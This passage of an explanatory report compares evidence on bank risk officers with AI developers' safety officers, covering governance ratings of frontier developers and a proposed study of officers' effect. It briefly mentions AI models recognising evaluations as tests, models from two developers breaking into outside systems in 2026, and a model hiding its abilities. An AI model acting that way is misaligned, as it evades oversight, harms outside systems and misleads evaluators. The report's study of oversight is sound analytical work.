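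| Return on assets in 2007–2008 | 89% higher |
| Tail risk in 1995–2010, comparing different banks | 5% lower |
| Tail risk in 1995–2010, comparing each bank with itself over time | 13% lower |

The difference in return on assets is expressed as a percentage of the crisis-year average, which was probably so low that a modest gap looks enormous. The researchers also urge caution about all the crisis figures, because they could not measure every way in which the banks may have differed. The estimates for the longer period are more reliable but smaller. They imply that a bank with a stronger index would lose 4.1% to 4.4% on its worst days instead of 4.7%.

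It is less clear how risk management protected the banks. Those with a high index seemed to have held fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but that difference largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks. They did find fewer bad loans at banks with a high index.

The researchers also examined the two parts of the index separately. The officer's relative pay was associated with higher profits during the crisis, while a more experienced and active board committee was associated with fewer bad loans, lower tail risk and better share returns. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither part alone was reliably linked to tail risk. The evidence therefore supports the combination of a powerful officer and an attentive board more than the officer alone.

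Outside the crisis years, banks with a high index had no better share returns than other banks. Investors gave them little reward for risk management until the crisis came, and employers may be just as slow to see the value of a safety officer.

### Officers who report to the board

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined whom banks' risk officers reported to and how the banks performed from July 2007 to December 2008. The data covered 372 North American banks but included the risk officer's reporting line for only 85 of the larger ones. The average bank among those 85 lost 26% of its share value over the period. The figures below allow for differences in size, capital and several other characteristics.

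| The risk officer reports to | Number of banks | Share return, compared with the last group | Return on equity, compared with the last group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board of directors | 7 | 24 percentage points better | 10 points better |
| The chief executive | 6 | 28 points worse | 17 points worse |
| Someone else, or the bank has no such officer | 72 | – | – |

These differences are very large, but they are based on only 13 banks. If one of the seven with a reporting line to the board had done 70 points better than expected for an unrelated reason, that would have raised the group's average by ten points.

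The six banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did much worse than most, which is also odd. Before the crisis, most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance chief and had little influence on strategy. An officer who reports to the chief executive should be at least as powerful. Perhaps a chief executive who supervises the officer directly can suppress warnings more easily, but the six banks may also have been unusual in other ways.

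About one in eight of the 372 banks gave its risk officer a seat on the executive board, but this had no reliable link to share returns. Having a risk committee was associated with worse returns, while more frequent meetings were associated with better ones. According to the paper's estimates, a bank with a committee did better than one without only if the committee met about seven times a year or more. The average committee met four times. This is consistent with some committees existing mostly for show, although banks may also have set up committees because they were already in trouble.

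Access to the board helps only if the directors want to hear about risk. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons did worse. They suggest that boards had pushed for the risks shareholders wanted at the time. A safety officer who reports to directors eager for the next release could have the same problem.

### Cause or caution

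All these comparisons could overstate the risk officer's effect, because a cautious bank might both take fewer risks and give its officer more power. In that case, giving a reckless bank an equally senior officer might achieve nothing. The comparisons could also make good officers look useless, if banks that plan to take big risks hire strong officers to manage them.

Ellul and Yerramilli tested these explanations using the Russian financial crisis of 1998, which hurt some American banks. If banks adjusted their risk management to the dangers they faced, the worst-hit banks should have strengthened theirs most. They did not, and their risk management remained weaker than other banks' over the following decade. This suggests that a bank's culture shapes both its risks and its risk management, which is the explanation in which the officer matters least.

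The researchers therefore tried to remove the effect of culture. They compared each bank with itself over time, which accounts for any caution that stays constant, and a higher index was still linked to lower tail risk. But a bank that becomes more cautious might promote its risk officer and sell risky assets in the same year. To find changes in risk management that did not come from the bank's own preferences, the researchers predicted each bank's later index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. Banks with a higher predicted index still had lower tail risk.

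This method works only if nothing else about banks of a given size affected their later risk. That assumption is debatable because large and small banks entered different businesses after Congress loosened banking law in 1999. The researchers conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot entirely explain the results.

Aebi and colleagues recorded reporting lines in 2006, so losses in the crisis cannot have caused them. But they could not fully separate the officer's effect from that of the bank's own caution. They controlled for how well each bank had performed in the 1998 crisis, and the reporting line still predicted performance among the 75 banks that already existed then.

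Strong risk management therefore probably reduced banks' losses, though perhaps by less than the headline figures. The evidence that reporting to the board helps is much weaker, and would be unconvincing without the other reasons to expect a benefit.

### From banks to AI developers

The reasons for having a risk officer are similar in finance and AI, because in both industries the people who understand a risk best have reasons to play it down. A trader can earn bonuses for years by taking a risk that rarely goes wrong, and outsiders struggle to tell this from skill. A research team can likewise win praise for a fast release before its dangers become apparent.

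But a bank risk officer can measure risk far better than a safety officer can. Banks have long records of how often borrowers default and can express most of their risks in money, so a risk officer can tell a trader that his position exceeds a limit. A safety officer may have to argue about an ability that no model had a year ago, using tests that the model might recognise as tests. A safety officer at an AI developer with the same powers would probably achieve less, at least until the tests improve.

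Another difference is that both bank studies mainly measure what happened to the bank and its shareholders, while much of the harm from AI falls on other people. The studies cannot show whether officers reduce that harm. An officer could protect a company from losses without protecting the public, for instance by insisting on contracts that make customers liable.

Researchers also have less data on AI developers than on banks. The crisis tested hundreds of banks at the same time, and all of them filed financial reports in a standard form. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and they seldom publish their safety officer's pay or how often their safety committee meets.

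### Surveys of chief AI officers

Apparently, no published study has yet linked chief AI officers or safety officers to the number of AI incidents. Schmitt's census of these executives and his study of their appointment announcements show how far the post has spread and how companies present it, but neither measures its effects.

Companies do publish surveys about financial returns. IBM published the best-known one in 2025 with the Dubai Future Foundation, a government body. It found that organisations with a chief AI officer earned about 10% more on their AI spending. The return was 36% higher where a central team ran or coordinated AI than where departments worked separately. IBM sells AI software and advice to these executives, and Dubai has chief AI officers of its own, so both sponsors had an interest in the post looking worthwhile.

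Even if its sponsors were neutral, the survey would be weak evidence of the officer's effect. A company that already does well from AI can more easily afford a chief AI officer, and an executive who reports the returns on AI may be reporting on their own work. The 10% also measures only the half of the job that involves promoting AI, since an officer who cancelled a profitable but dangerous system would lower the company's return.

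### Ratings of developers' governance

Two independent ratings of AI developers are the closest equivalent to the banking index. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, rated 12 developers' frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The governance criteria cover who makes decisions, who challenges them, audit, board oversight, risk culture and openness.

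One criterion was whether the company has an executive risk officer, and the median score was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each got 25% for mentioning a related role. OpenAI was not among these companies, although it has had a head of preparedness on and off since 2023. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. Most companies could improve a lot by copying their rivals. A company that matched its rivals' best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75% overall, compared with a median of 20%.

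The other rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. The table shows the five companies that appear in both ratings.

| Company | SaferAI: risk governance | Future of Life Institute: governance and accountability | Future of Life Institute: safety frameworks |
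|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B | B− |
| OpenAI | 35% | C | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | F | D |
| Meta | 15% | D+ | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C− | C |

The institute's governance grade has little to do with officers, so Anthropic's B is not a judgment of its safety officer. One of the grade's four indicators covers whether the company's legal structure puts safety before profit, and the other three cover whistleblowing. The reviewers considered officers in the separate grade for safety frameworks, where they credited Anthropic for having one. The institute also advised Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer, because it was unclear who there could halt a release over its executives' objections.

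The two ratings are also less independent than they look. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks, although the institute's own panel decided the grades.

SaferAI read only the published frameworks and checked whether they contained a commitment, not how well it worked. A company could therefore score well for an officer whom everyone ignores, or badly because its framework doesn't mention a powerful one. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI as an example of a company whose promise meant little, because it released its Grok 4 model without a model card despite having committed to share its test results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came second for governance with 38%. They rated the version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026, so Anthropic's score is out of date.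 SaferAI updated its ratings in July.

The institute's panel could consider events as well as documents, and found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba fell short of the companies' policies. But it relied mostly on public information and on a questionnaire that only five of the nine companies returned, and it had to assume that official reports were true. Neither rating can show how often an officer objects or what happens after an objection.

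Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the highest governance grades, both had models break into outside systems in 2026. These incidents do not show that good governance is useless, because both companies have unusually capable models and Anthropic found its cases by looking for them. Any study that counts incidents has to account for differences in model capability and in how hard each company searches, since a company that never searched would have a cleaner record.

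### A study that could answer the question

A better study would record what officers recommend, what their organisations then do, and how much harm follows. Several developers could run it together.

Before each major decision, the officer would record whether she recommends going ahead, going ahead with conditions, delaying or stopping, and estimate the chance of a defined kind of harm over the next six months. An outsider, such as the external auditor that the White House Accord requires, would keep a dated copy so that nobody could rewrite the record later. After enough decisions, researchers could check whether harms were more common after the decisions she had rated riskier. If her warnings turned out to be no better than chance, she should not be given more power, however independent she is.

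The researchers would also count how often executives overruled her. That number can mislead on its own, as two imaginary companies show.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Objections in the officer's first draft | 12 | 12 |
| Objections that reached the chief executive | 10 | 3 |
| Objections that the chief executive overruled | 2 | 0 |
| Objections that changed the decision | 8 | 3 |

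Company A overrules its officer a fifth of the time and Company B never does, but at Company B nine objections were dropped before anyone senior saw them. The log therefore has to include first drafts and the reason each objection was dropped, since engineers will have fixed the problem in some cases.

To compare incidents, the companies would need to agree in advance on what counts as one and search equally hard throughout. They can plant faults to estimate what share of incidents their monitoring catches. Suppose a company catches 40% of planted faults in the first year and finds eight real incidents. The true number is probably about 20. The next year it catches 80% and finds 12, which suggests a true number of about 15. The count has risen by half, although the estimated number of incidents has fallen by a quarter. The researchers would also have to adjust for how much people used the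 models.

A study would mainly compare companies that moved their officer's reporting line to the board with companies that did not, before and after the move. A single company's record would not be enough, because companies tend to reorganise after a bad year, and an unusually bad year is usually followed by a more ordinary one regardless of the reporting line. If several companies had already decided to make the change, they could draw lots for the order, so that the most worried companies did not all move early.

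Serious incidents would still be too rare to show an effect quickly. Suppose each company has two a year, and reporting to the board halves that. For an 80% chance of telling the improvement from luck, the researchers would need about 46 incidents at the companies that kept the old arrangement and 23 at those that switched to board reporting. With three companies in each group, this would take nearly eight years. If they also counted minor incidents, and each company had 20 incidents a year, it would take about nine months. But minor incidents are useful only if they have the same causes as serious ones. A company could become very good at stopping its models from submitting web forms by mistake and still miss a model that hides its abilities.

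Developers' lawyers would probably object, because a log of rejected warnings could be damaging in court. The researchers could publish only totals, but a judge might still demand the log itself.

A public agency might therefore be a better place to start. The Department of Veterans Affairs has well over 100 hospitals using the same AI chat tools. It could appoint a safety officer for the tools at each hospital, then randomly assign some officers to report to their hospital's management and the rest to the National Center for Patient Safety. Reviewers could check a random sample of AI-drafted notes at every hospital for errors, without waiting for staff to report them. The results would apply more directly to government officers than to those at frontier developers, but the department could have them within a year or two.
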